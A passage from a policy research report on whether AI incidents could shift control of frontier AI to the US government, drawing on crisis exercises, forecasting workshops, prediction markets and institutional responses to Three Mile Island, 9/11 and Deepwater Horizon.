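Exercises are good at revealing what officials lack. If 15 senior policymakers cannot agree on when cyberattacks become a national crisis, their governments probably have no agreed threshold either. Exercises can also expose choices that might go unnoticed in a written plan, such as the choice in Viral Uplift between restricting models and pursuing attackers. These findings don't depend much on whether the crisis happens as written.

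Claims about who would win a struggle for control are less reliable, partly because facilitators influence the result. Intelligence Rising lets players attempt almost any policy, and the facilitator decides whether it works. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators ruled differently on attempts to nationalize a company. The finding that nationalization is easier in China therefore reflects the facilitators' views of China as well as the players' decisions. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the lessons, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

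Some findings are also built into the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments in their game were slow and mostly reactive, but they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments that don't act early. The result shows how players cope with being behind, but it is much weaker evidence that real governments would fall behind.

The choice of roles matters just as much. In the European exercises everyone played a minister, so no player could defend the developer, threaten to move it abroad or offer the government a deal. Intelligence Rising does give companies a team, but it focuses on a few powerful actors. Early experiments with other teams suggested that those unable to build or directly govern advanced AI had few moves and rarely changed the outcome. Such actors may have little influence in reality too, or the result may reflect the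 game's lack of courts. Either way, the design makes it hard for control to end up spread among many actors.

Players are rarely a representative sample of the officials who would handle a real crisis. Of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, 21 took place in Britain and seven in the United States. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. RAND recruits more officials, but Smith and colleagues show that its groups vary widely. In one of the four Robot Insurgency runs, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND also made small changes to that scenario between runs.

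Even with perfect players, a small number of exercises can produce a unanimous result when many untested groups would have disagreed. Suppose all six Two Moonshots groups had recommended a partnership with the leading company. If 39% of such groups would recommend something else, six agreements in a row would still happen about one time in 20. For the same chance of unanimity, the share of groups that would disagree is 26% with ten exercises, as in Viral Uplift, and 63% with three, as in Europe.

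Comparisons between exercises are even weaker, because the exercises differ in more than the type of incident. Viral Uplift and the European exercises both involve misuse, but they differ in country, kind of harm, and whether the state had paid for the model. A better test would give similar groups the same government, companies and laws, and change only the type of incident. One participant would play the developer and another a judge, and the organizers would record who controlled each of the six decisions before and after the incident.

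## Probability estimates from forecasters and markets

Several groups of forecasters have estimated the chance that the US government takes control of frontier AI. Their headline estimates range from 13% to 78%, largely because they cover different events. None of these forecasts is conditional on an AI incident, so the chance of government control after one has to be inferred.

### A workshop on government-led AI projects

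The most careful estimate comes from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney's account of a three-hour online workshop run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part. The experts' past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and two large AI companies.

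The forecasts concerned the first "AIR-10" system, an AI that makes leading teams' research on AI algorithms ten times faster. In principle, researchers could test for this by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system. The system would qualify if judges who didn't know which teams had used it rated the work equally good.

Participants estimated the chance that a US government-led project would build AIR-10, assuming that an American developer built it by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when development started and stopped and also obtained the finished model to deploy as it saw fit. A project would not count if the president could halt training but never received the model, or if a law gave the government a copy of a model that a company had trained by itself.

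The workshop used the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), which does not push people towards a consensus. Participants first made private forecasts and wrote down their reasons. They then read one another's pseudonymous answers, looked at data on past inventions, discussed their disagreements and made final forecasts, which the organizers averaged.

| Form of government-led project | What it means | Average forecast |
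|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% |
| Single contractor | One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| Government laboratory | One government laboratory runs the project throughout | 4% |
| Nationalized company | A private company starts the project and a government laboratory finishes it | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build the system | 3% |
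| Any of these | | 34% |

The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants also gave ranges they were 90% confident contained the best possible answer, and these averaged 11% to 61%.

Consortia came first partly because four participants expected the government to avoid picking a winner among close competitors. The category is also broad, since it covers any project with at least two laboratories. The 4% for a nationalized company covers only seizures during the final project, not hard nationalization in general. A company seized before the project began would count as a government laboratory, and a seizure of the finished model would not count at all. Two participants thought the government was more likely to seize a finished model than to seize a company during development, because officials might not recognize what a training run was about to produce.

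If the government led the project, participants saw a 46% chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would make most of the decisions. Multiplying this by the 34% chance of a government-led project gives about a 16% chance of a military or intelligence-led project. That leaves 18% for a project under another part of the government and 66% for no government-led project. The same calculation puts the chance of a military or intelligence-led project at 21% for the experts and 11% for the forecasters.

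Four participants favoured a military or intelligence agency because national security would be the main reason to start a project. Others pointed to the Energy Department's supercomputers, or to the foreign researchers a military project might exclude. After the workshop, Anderson-Samways and Delaney used past government-led inventions to calculate a 77% chance of military or intelligence control. That figure might have raised participants' estimates had they seen it, since eight of the 11 raised their main forecast after seeing other historical data.

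Discussion changed few participants' minds. Their first answers explained about 90% of the variation in their final ones, so the 34% figure is close to an average of the opinions they arrived with. They formed those opinions before the government's interventions in 2026.

The participants' comments contain a little evidence about incidents. One said a sudden disaster could lead to nationalization, while another replied that the government would probably know about the companies' progress and not be surprised. Five participants thought legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. Participants cited a rival's breakthrough more often than a disaster as a reason to expect coercion, much as in the crisis exercises.

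### Base rates from past inventions

The historical data came from 35 American innovations in five overlapping reference classes. Government-led projects accounted for 78% of megaprojects, 63% of ambitious scientific technologies, 57% of technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, 40% of general-purpose technologies and 23% of notable AI models. A statistical tool that treated all five classes as equally relevant gave a 59% chance of a government-led AIR-10 project, with a range of 21% to 88%. Participants' final estimates were far lower, perhaps because the most similar class, past AI, had the lowest rate.

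A separate online analysis started from an overlapping list of about 27 inventions made between 1886 and 2023. It defined control as the power to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment, and counted the US government as controlling 28% of the inventions. This figure is lower than the workshop's partly because the list includes inventions from other countries, which the workshop's data left out. The rate was 35% during wars and the Cold War, compared with 19% in peacetime, and 38% for the most expensive projects, compared with 24% for cheaper ones. Adjusting for these two factors raised the estimate for AGI only slightly, to 30% or 31%.

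One reader objected to how the analysis coded government control. The analysis gave the aeroplane a zero because the Wright brothers were private inventors, even though Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman built aircraft for the government during the Second World War. It also gave the human genome a zero, despite large-scale American public funding. The analyst replied that nobody knows which stage of AGI development will matter most, and that the labels are reasonable on average. But there are so few cases that changing those two zeros to ones would raise the base rate from 28% to about 35%.

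The objection is especially relevant to AI incidents because frontier AI already exists in private hands. A useful base rate would measure how often governments take over technologies that others have already invented, which a list of who invented what cannot show. The workshop's data contained no case in which the government nationalized a company partway through a project, but it did not count takeovers after the invention was finished.

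### Prediction markets on government control

Prediction markets and forecasting sites ask about takeovers more directly. Metaculus combines the forecasts of its users, Kalshi is an exchange where people bet real money, and Manifold uses play money. The main questions and their latest dated figures are:

- Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), which covers any company "or project before 2029", stood at 20% among 82 forecasters in autumn 2025. An undated listing on Metaculus put it at 23%.
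- Kalshi's "Will the US government take control of any AI company or project before 2030?" requires "operational control" of a private company or project. It stood at 37% on 18 March 2026, according to the price tracker PredictMarketCap, and at 40% in early June, according to Octagon AI, a market-analysis service.
- Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* has a deadline of 2030 and requires "direct managerial authority". It stood at 21% in February 2026.
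- Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027* includes a power to override the board on developing or deploying models. It stood at 14% in April 2026, with four traders.
- Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* requires federal "ownership or control" of a major AI laboratory. It stood at 23% in September 2025, with nine traders.
- Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has a deadline of 1 January 2030. In September 2025, it gave 78% for "soft nationalization" of any frontier AI company and 47% for "hard nationalization".

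The last question shows how much definitions matter, because the same traders gave both figures for the same companies and deadline. Hard nationalization requires majority government ownership, or control so complete that, for example, staff become federal employees. Soft nationalization requires the government to meet one condition in at least two of the three areas of management, operations and finance. Compulsory approval of foreign customers would count under operations, and compulsory profit-sharing would count under finance. The answer for soft nationalization could therefore be yes while the company still decided what to train and when to release it.

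If the government forcibly shut OpenAI down, that would count as taking control under the OpenAI question, even if no official ever managed the company. The same shutdown might not count as "operational control" on Kalshi. The two markets might therefore resolve in opposite ways after a misalignment accident, when the government's first move could well be a shutdown order.

Different deadlines explain only part of the gap between Metaculus's 20% and Kalshi's 40%. If the annual risk stayed constant, moving the Metaculus deadline from the start of 2029 to the start of 2030 would raise its estimate only to about 25%. Much of the rest probably comes from different crowds, thin trading and estimates made on different dates. In September 2025, two Manifold questions on similar forms of nationalization stood at 23% and 47%, a gap that a one-year difference in deadline cannot plausibly explain.

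Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite a lower forecast specifically about building the technology, a 2025 Metaculus figure of 13% for a government project developing the first "transformative AI". Their workshop's 34% was conditional on an American developer reaching AIR-10 by 2035, whereas the Metaculus question was not restricted to the United States.

### How prices moved in 2026

Kalshi's price rose only three percentage points between mid-March and early June 2026. During those months, Anthropic disclosed Mythos's hacking abilities and Trump signed the executive order on early access to models. Traders may not have seen either event as a step towards operational control, but the market was too small to infer much from its price. Only 419 contracts had changed hands, each worth at most a dollar. The price also fell nine points on 16 April and recovered two days later, for no known reason.

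These prices predate the Commerce Department's 12 June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so they don't show how traders judged that order or the incidents that followed. An earlier 15-point rise in the OpenAI market is a reason for caution about reading prices as reactions to events. Manifold's chart links the rise to the publication of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an argument about the future rather than a government action.

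Public comments about ownership could move a different kind of market, on whether the US government will take stakes in companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on 5 June Trump spoke favourably of making the public a partner in AI companies. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he raised the possibility of government stakes again in an interview with TIME. Under the rules of Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in*, direct federal equity by the end of 2026 is enough for a yes. A small shareholding could therefore settle that market without giving the government control over any of the main decisions about frontier AI.

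### Forecasts of harm, restrictions and authoritarianism

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) and the general public, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

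Both expert groups gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, comes by 2031, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. They mentioned deliberate weaponization less often. Few scenarios and exercises cover ordinary AI errors, and these forecasts make that gap more serious.

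The panel also forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The June order came two days after the survey closed, but it did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. The forecast therefore does not cover cases where a government forces a leading model off the market after its release. Forecasters who expected a later date argued that voluntary restraint by companies would make government action less necessary.

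Another question used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median forecasts were that this number would stay about the same through 2040. But experts gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight, which include the United States, would also become authoritarian if AI progress is rapid. This is some reason to take the risk of concentrated political power seriously, but the forecast doesn't cover who would run frontier AI in any of these countries.

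### Estimating control after an incident

If no one has forecast the chance of government control after an incident, readers can estimate it from a forecast of the overall chance. The overall chance is an average of the chances with and without an incident, weighted by how likely an incident is.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the overall chance of control is 20%, the chance of an incident is 30%, and the chance of control without an incident is 10%. Worlds without an incident contribute 70% × 10%, or 7 percentage points, to the overall figure. The other 13 points must come from worlds with an incident, so the chance of control given an incident is 13 ÷ 30, or about 43%.

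| Overall chance of control | Chance of an incident | Control without an incident | Control given an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 30% | 5% | 55% |
| 20% | 30% | 15% | 32% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 15% | 10% | 77% |
| 40% | 30% | 10% | Impossible (110%) |

The answer is very sensitive to the inputs, especially the chance of an incident. If incidents are rarer, control must be more likely after one to produce the same overall forecast. In the last row, which uses Kalshi's 40%, the three inputs contradict one another. Someone who accepts both the 40% and a 30% chance of an incident must think control has at least a 14% chance without an incident.

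The definition of an incident matters just as much. The panel's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion excludes near misses and leaked warnings. If any event that provokes a government response counts, an incident before 2030 is close to certain, so the chance of control given an incident is almost the same as the overall chance.

Even if the 43% estimate is reliable, it does not show that incidents cause government control, because rapid AI progress could separately make both more likely. The estimate also covers control by any part of the government. Multiplying it by the workshop's 46% military share gives about a 20% chance of military or intelligence control after an incident, but this assumes that incidents do not affect which agency leads. The split between agencies would probably be different after a Chinese attack than after a hospital accident.

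## Institutions created after Three Mile Island, 9/11 and Deepwater Horizon

New institutions followed three American disasters: the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Private companies ran the reactor, the aircraft and the drilling rig. These cases are therefore better evidence of who takes charge after a privately run technology causes a disaster than lists of inventions, which show only who built it.

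### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, which turned a minor fault into the worst accident at a commercial nuclear plant up to that time. Little radiation escaped, but the reactor never ran again.

The plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, first lost control of public information. It had initially played down the accident, and within three days officials and reporters no longer trusted it. The White House and Pennsylvania's governor agreed that Harold Denton of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would make all statements about the state of the plant, while the governor's office would speak about evacuation. The company kept running the reactor but had no official role in explaining its condition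 to the public.

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission's report, *The Need For Change* (1979), held the utility, its suppliers and the NRC responsible. Other investigators had blamed the operators, including the NRC's inspectors, who concluded that there would have been no accident if the operators had followed their procedures. The commission found that the operators had poor training and confusing instructions, and that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor system, had warned 13 months before the accident that operators might wrongly turn off the emergency cooling, but nobody sent them new instructions. The commission concluded that the NRC could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its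 existing organization, staff and attitudes.

The commissioners investigating Three Mile Island blamed the regulator as well as the plant's operators. They proposed abolishing the NRC's five-member board and giving its powers to a single administrator whom the president could remove. If they had blamed only the operators, better training might have seemed enough.

In *Remarks Announcing Actions in Response to the Commission's Report*, Carter (1979) kept the NRC's board but promised its chairman much more power. He decided to replace the sitting chairman with someone from outside the agency, put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge of emergency work outside the plants, and sped up a plan to station a federal inspector at every reactor. He supported the NRC's pause in licensing new plants but wanted it to end within six months, because events in Iran had shown the danger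 of depending on foreign oil.

The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980), which took effect that October, gives the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission alone the power to declare an emergency at a licensed plant, issue orders and decide specific policies. The chairman must give the other commissioners a full report once the emergency ends. The full commission still makes the rules, sets general policy and decides formal cases, but the other four commissioners lost their share of command in a crisis and much of their say over daily management. During the negotiations, Carter (1980) amended the plan to give them a larger part in choosing senior staff.

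The owners of Three Mile Island kept their reactors. The NRC proposed fining Metropolitan Edison $155,000, the most the law allowed, according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. The NRC hurt the owners much more by keeping Unit 1, which the accident had not damaged, shut until 1985.

### Why the nuclear industry's own body had force

By the time Kemeny's team reported on 30 October 1979, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards and inspects its members' plants. No law or presidential order required them to create it. A team that includes staff from other plants spends two weeks at a site and lists what needs to improve. The site's managers then write a plan for making the improvements.

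INPO membership is voluntary, but one reason utilities comply is that another accident like Three Mile Island could turn the public against every reactor in the country. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says the utilities gave INPO ample authority to press individual members because the actions of any one of them affect all the others. Embarrassment also encourages compliance. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an annual closed session at which chief executives see how their plants rank against everyone else's.

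Money probably matters as much. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the owners of the other reactors must contribute. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, calls this a suicide pact and argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. His essay is a polemic against the NRC, but the incentive he describes is real, because owners who may have to pay for an accident at another plant have good reason to want that plant strictly inspected.

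INPO also worked alongside a regulator, the NRC, that could close a plant. The Kemeny Commission wanted the industry to police itself in addition to meeting stricter federal standards. It is therefore hard to say how much INPO would have achieved without the NRC.

Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but Camacho reported in April that several reactor start-ups were reluctant to join (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026). One advanced-reactor company, TerraPower, has joined (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). The others may be hesitating because a start-up without a working reactor has less to lose from another company's accident.

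### The attacks of 11 September 2001

The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and American officials blamed al-Qaeda, a foreign terrorist group, within days. At home, blame fell on airport security and on intelligence agencies that had not shared what they knew. Congress dealt with the airport security and intelligence failures at very different speeds.

After the 9/11 attacks, airport security changed first. Airlines had been responsible for screening passengers and usually hired contractors to do it, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supervised. On 19 November 2001, ten weeks after the attacks, President Bush signed a law that gave the job to a new Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The TSA had one year to put federal screeners in the country's airports, and it hired tens of thousands of people to meet the deadline.

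This happened quickly because it was clear which checkpoints the hijackers had passed through, frightened passengers were staying at home, and the airlines were not eager to keep responsibility for screening, which was expensive and had just gone so badly. The main dispute was whether the screeners should be federal employees. The Senate voted 100–0 for a bill requiring this, while the House initially preferred to allow contractors.

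Creating the Department of Homeland Security took 14 months because it meant taking staff and money from powerful departments. Bush began with a small White House office under Tom Ridge, which could coordinate agencies but not command them. He resisted calls for a full department until June 2002. Congress then spent months arguing about job protections for transferred staff, and Bush signed the law on 25 November 2002, after the midterm elections.

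The Department of Homeland Security absorbed all or part of 22 agencies. The Treasury lost the Customs Service and the Secret Service, the Justice Department lost most immigration work, and the Transportation Department lost the Coast Guard and the TSA, which it had run for little more than a year. The new department was created to prevent terrorism, but it did not control the FBI or the CIA, the main agencies that gathered intelligence about terrorists.

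### The intelligence director's limited powers

Reform of the intelligence agencies took more than three years. Congress did not create an independent commission on the 9/11 attacks until November 2002, and the commission reported in July 2004. *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (Nicola, 2004) explains that the commission proposed replacing the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and nominally led the other agencies, with a new director who would manage the national intelligence programme and oversee centres on particular subjects. The commission complained, among other things, that the old director did not control the agencies' money.

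Bush endorsed creating a new intelligence director in August 2004 and signed the law on 17 December. The Act abolished the old post and divided its work between a Director of National Intelligence and a separate director of the CIA (Congressional Research Service, 2004). The CIA's head most clearly lost authority, having previously led the whole intelligence community, at least on paper.

The Pentagon protected itself much better. By most estimates, it controlled about 80% of intelligence spending, and its allies in the House held up the bill until negotiators agreed to preserve the authority of department heads. The NSA and the satellite agencies stayed in the Defense Department.

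As a result, the first director had wide responsibilities but rather narrow powers. The director could "develop and determine" the national intelligence budget, a stronger role than the old director had. But without the department head's consent, the director could move less than $150 million a year out of any department or agency, and less than 5% of its national intelligence funds. The director could also transfer up to 100 people to a new intelligence centre. The statute, which Justia reproduces, bars the director's office from being part of the Executive Office of the President, so the director had no place on the White House staff.

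When Bush nominated John Negroponte as the first director in 2005, the Congressional Research Service considered the job's responsibilities clearer than the old director's, but its extra authority still uncertain. That uncertainty mattered in 2009, when the third director, Dennis Blair, claimed the right to choose the senior American intelligence representative in each foreign country, a role that had always gone to the CIA's station chief. The CIA resisted, and the White House took its side.

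For the same reason, forecasts of who would control AI shouldn't rely too heavily on official titles. The director of national intelligence chairs the White House's AI task force because the president assigned the role, not because of the powers Congress granted in 2004.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for nearly three months. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton had supplied the cement that failed to seal the well. The government's regulator, the Minerals Management Service, was also criticized. It leased the seabed to oil companies, inspected their safety and collected their royalties, so it had reasons to encourage the drilling it policed.

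Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) on 19 May 2010, 29 days after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The Interior Department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010) quotes him as saying that leasing, enforcement and revenue collection had to be separate. The well was still leaking, and President Obama had not yet appointed a commission to investigate. Salazar could act this quickly because the agency had no statute of its own. In the Interior Department's *Secretary's Priority Message* (2010), he reminded its 1,700 employees that it had existed only by secretarial order since 1982.

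The order took more than a year to carry out. A separate revenue office opened on 1 October 2010. A year later, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over inspections. Officials who promoted drilling no longer had authority over the inspectors, but both bureaus still answered to the interior secretary.

In late May, the department also ordered an industry-wide, six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the suspension in June, and Salazar issued a revised one in July, which he lifted in October. The ruling gave the industry some leverage, but the government still controlled when drilling could resume.

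In January 2011, Obama's Oil Spill Commission called for a more independent safety authority than Interior had planned. Its *Changing Business as Usual* blamed all three companies for making decisions that saved time and money without fully appreciating the risks. It also showed that the government had left much authority to the industry. There were no meaningful federal rules on cementing a well, and many existing rules copied standards from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which was also the industry's main lobbyist. For years the API had resisted a rule requiring companies to run a complete safety management system. Interior imposed such a rule in September 2010.

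### A weaker copy of INPO

The commission had considered recommending an oil industry version of INPO, and two INPO officials attended one of its meetings in August 2010, according to Claims Journal (2010). In March 2011, the API announced a Center for Offshore Safety. Bud's Offshore Energy's *API to establish offshore safety center* (2011) called the decision encouraging but said the details would be critical. The centre uses independent auditors to check companies' safety management. But the API placed it in its own standards division, so the centre remained part of the industry's lobby.

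Five years later, the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* still called for an independent safety body with no advocacy role, and suggested separating the centre from the API. The centre's director replied that it had already carried out several of the recommended programmes, but acknowledged that not every company was a member (Oil & Gas Journal, *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, 2016).

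Offshore drilling's safety program probably differs from INPO more in what a company loses by refusing inspections than in the inspections themselves. Reactor owners can be billed at any time for another owner's accident. The drilling suspension also cost other companies money because of BP's failure, but only for a few months.

The government has since partly reversed its reforms. On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* justifies the merger as a way to reduce duplication, and leaves the post-2010 safety rules and the separate revenue office in place. It also attributes the Deepwater Horizon disaster mainly to failures by companies, not to the old agency's structure.

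Critics disagree. In *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, Stevenson (2026) reported warnings from people who had investigated offshore regulation after the spill. Juliette Kayyem, who worked on the federal response to the spill, told E&E News in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* that licensing tends to take priority over safety when one body handles both. The dispute shows that blame for an incident can still affect who has control long afterward, because there is much less reason to keep the regulators apart if only the companies were at fault in 2010.

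### The attack and the accidents compared

| Institution | Time from disaster to founding decision | What created it | Who lost authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Under 7 months | An agreement among utilities | Individual utilities, to their peers |
| Stronger NRC chairman | 18 months, to taking effect | A presidential plan that Congress could reject | The other four commissioners |
| Transportation Security Administration | 10 weeks | A law | Airlines, their contractors and the FAA |
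| Department of Homeland Security | 14 months | A law | The Treasury, Justice and Transportation departments |
| Director of National Intelligence | 39 months | A law | The head of the CIA |
| Separate offshore bureaus | 29 days, plus 16 months to finish | An order by the interior secretary | The Minerals Management Service |
| Center for Offshore Safety | 11 months | The API's board | Almost nobody |

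After 9/11, the US government created the Transportation Security Administration, the Department of Homeland Security and the post of Director of National Intelligence. After Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon, it reorganized existing regulators, and each industry set up its own safety body. This fits the idea that the remedy depends on who is blamed. An outside enemy is a reason to give the state more capacity. When a company and its regulator have both failed, it is harder to justify giving that regulator more power without reforming it first.

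However, the TSA and the Department of Homeland Security, both created after 9/11, were civilian rather than military, and in the intelligence reform the Pentagon mainly kept what it already had. The accidents did not always disperse power either. After Three Mile Island, Carter's plan concentrated emergency authority in one person, in response to the complaint that the NRC lacked clear leadership. After Deepwater Horizon, Salazar's order divided the Minerals Management Service, in response to the complaint that it had conflicting goals.

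The government did not take over the companies in any of the three cases. It came closest in airport screening, where federal employees replaced a private workforce. The airlines kept their aircraft, and 10 days after the attacks Congress approved $5 billion in aid and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees for them. Officials needed air travel, nuclear power and oil production to continue, and they could get the changes they wanted without managing the businesses themselves.

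### How far the pattern carries over to AI

After a misuse attack, the government might follow the model of the TSA, which took over airport security checkpoints while the airlines kept operating the aircraft. The AI equivalent would be an agency that vets customers for the strongest models while companies continue to train and run them. A developer might also receive public money, as the airlines did, if officials saw it mainly as a victim.

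The nuclear and offshore oil industries each had a federal regulator that could refuse permission to operate, so reformers had something to reorganize. Frontier AI has no such regulator, but the NSA and the Commerce Department have reviewed models before release since June 2026. If a model they had reviewed caused a serious accident, investigators could blame them as Kemeny's team blamed the NRC, and control might move away from the executive branch or to a new office within it.

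The few chief executives of AI companies can agree on an industry body faster than dozens of utilities can. But most utilities in 1979 sold electricity in separate territories, so they could compare failures without helping a competitor. AI companies compete for the same customers, and the details of a safety failure may reveal how a model works. The law also doesn't make one developer pay for another's accident. Unless Congress or insurers changed that, an AI safety body would probably resemble the Center for Offshore Safety more than INPO. The small number of AI companies also makes a takeover more practical than it would have been with 72 operating reactors spread across many owners.

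The biggest difference between frontier AI and the technologies involved in Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon is its military value. The Pentagon did not need Metropolitan Edison's reactor or BP's well. The government already ran its own nuclear weapons programme, so Three Mile Island tested only the civilian side of nuclear technology. Much the same AI model can write advertisements and find weaknesses in an enemy's networks. After an accident, officials might want to restrain a developer and also secure its technology for themselves, a temptation they did not face in 1979 or 2010.

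AI also changes faster than institutions do. Kemeny's investigation took six months, and the resulting plan took almost another year. An AI company could release several generations of models in that time, so a commission's findings might describe systems that nobody still used. This gives an advantage to officials who can act by order, as Salazar did. But a later secretary can reverse such an order just as easily, as the 2026 merger shows. The institutions that Congress created after 9/11 took longer to build but have lasted.

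Control would be more likely to go to the security agencies if a foreign attacker were blamed, though the example of 9/11 may make this effect look stronger than it is. The SolarWinds hack was also a foreign attack, and it mostly strengthened a civilian cyberdefence agency. If a foreign government stole a model from a careless American company and used it in an attack, Congress might expand the intelligence agencies and impose new duties on developers in the same year.

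### What three cases can support

9/11 was the only attack among the three disasters and by far the deadliest. The Oil Spill Commission counted 11 deaths from Deepwater Horizon, and the Kemeny Commission expected Three Mile Island to cause fewer than ten extra cancer deaths, possibly none. The size of the government's response in 2001 could therefore reflect the number of deaths rather than the type of incident. Even if neither mattered and the security state grew after one of the three disasters by chance, there would be a one-in-three chance of that disaster being the attack.

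The absence of takeovers in these three cases is weak evidence. As with the three European crisis exercises, three matching results cannot rule out that most cases would go the other way. The cases are also not a random sample. They are famous partly because new institutions followed them, so they provide little evidence of how often a disaster changes nothing. For example, the government gained almost no new authority after the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

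Other cases do not fit this pattern. After an American killed 168 people in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Congress passed an antiterrorism law in 1996 but created no new department. In Japan, the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident led to a government takeover. The plant's owner, TEPCO, could not pay for compensation and the clean-up by itself, and in 2012 the government acquired a majority of its voting rights for one trillion yen. A government might similarly take over an AI developer that owed more in damages than it could pay, even if officials had never wanted to run it.

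## Studies of whether crises concentrate power

Three famous disasters are too few to show whether crises usually concentrate power. Economists and political scientists have looked for a pattern in wars, disasters and terrorist attacks across many countries. They mostly measure how much power governments gain over legislatures, courts and citizens, so applying their results to frontier AI requires some guesswork.

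### The ratchet argument

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan* that crises did much to enlarge American government in the twentieth century. In a war or depression, the government spends more and takes on new powers. Afterwards it reverses much of this growth but not all of it, so it starts the next crisis larger. Higgs called this the ratchet effect. For example, a government might spend 10% of national income before a war, 40% during it and 15% afterwards.

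According to an encyclopedia entry from Econlib, some of the extra power that governments gain in a crisis survives in statutes, agency decisions and court rulings, where later officials can use it. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. The entry also describes a change in ideology, in which people who have lived under a larger government become more willing to accept one.

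The Defense Production Act fits this pattern well, because Congress let its power to requisition property lapse after the Korean War but kept the power to put government orders ahead of other orders.

The main criticism of Higgs's theory comes from the economist Tyler Cowen, whose argument persuaded a writer at Econlib (2014) to abandon the theory after believing it for over a decade. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet its government is among the largest in the developed world relative to the economy. Many Western governments were already growing before 1914. Cowen concludes that most of the growth in government would have happened without war.

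This is a good objection to the claim that crises are the main cause of big government. It is weaker against the narrower claim that crises leave particular powers behind, which matters more for AI. Sweden's large welfare state does not show that Sweden would have acquired anything like the Defense Production Act in peacetime. But Cowen's point suggests that if Washington is gradually gaining control of frontier AI anyway, people may credit an incident with causing changes that it only brought forward.

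### Disasters that bring attention without change

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies "focusing events", which are sudden, rare and harmful events that make the public and officials pay attention to a problem. His *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Attention usually rises after a large disaster, but lasting policy changes follow much less reliably.

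The response to a disaster depends largely on who is ready to use the attention it brings. Earthquake scientists and engineers were organized and had proposals for research and safer buildings, so an earthquake gave them a chance to press for both. For a long time there was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief payments. Congress had argued over oil spill bills since the 1970s, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months of the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska. Nuclear accidents mobilize well-organized supporters and opponents of nuclear power, who can block each other.

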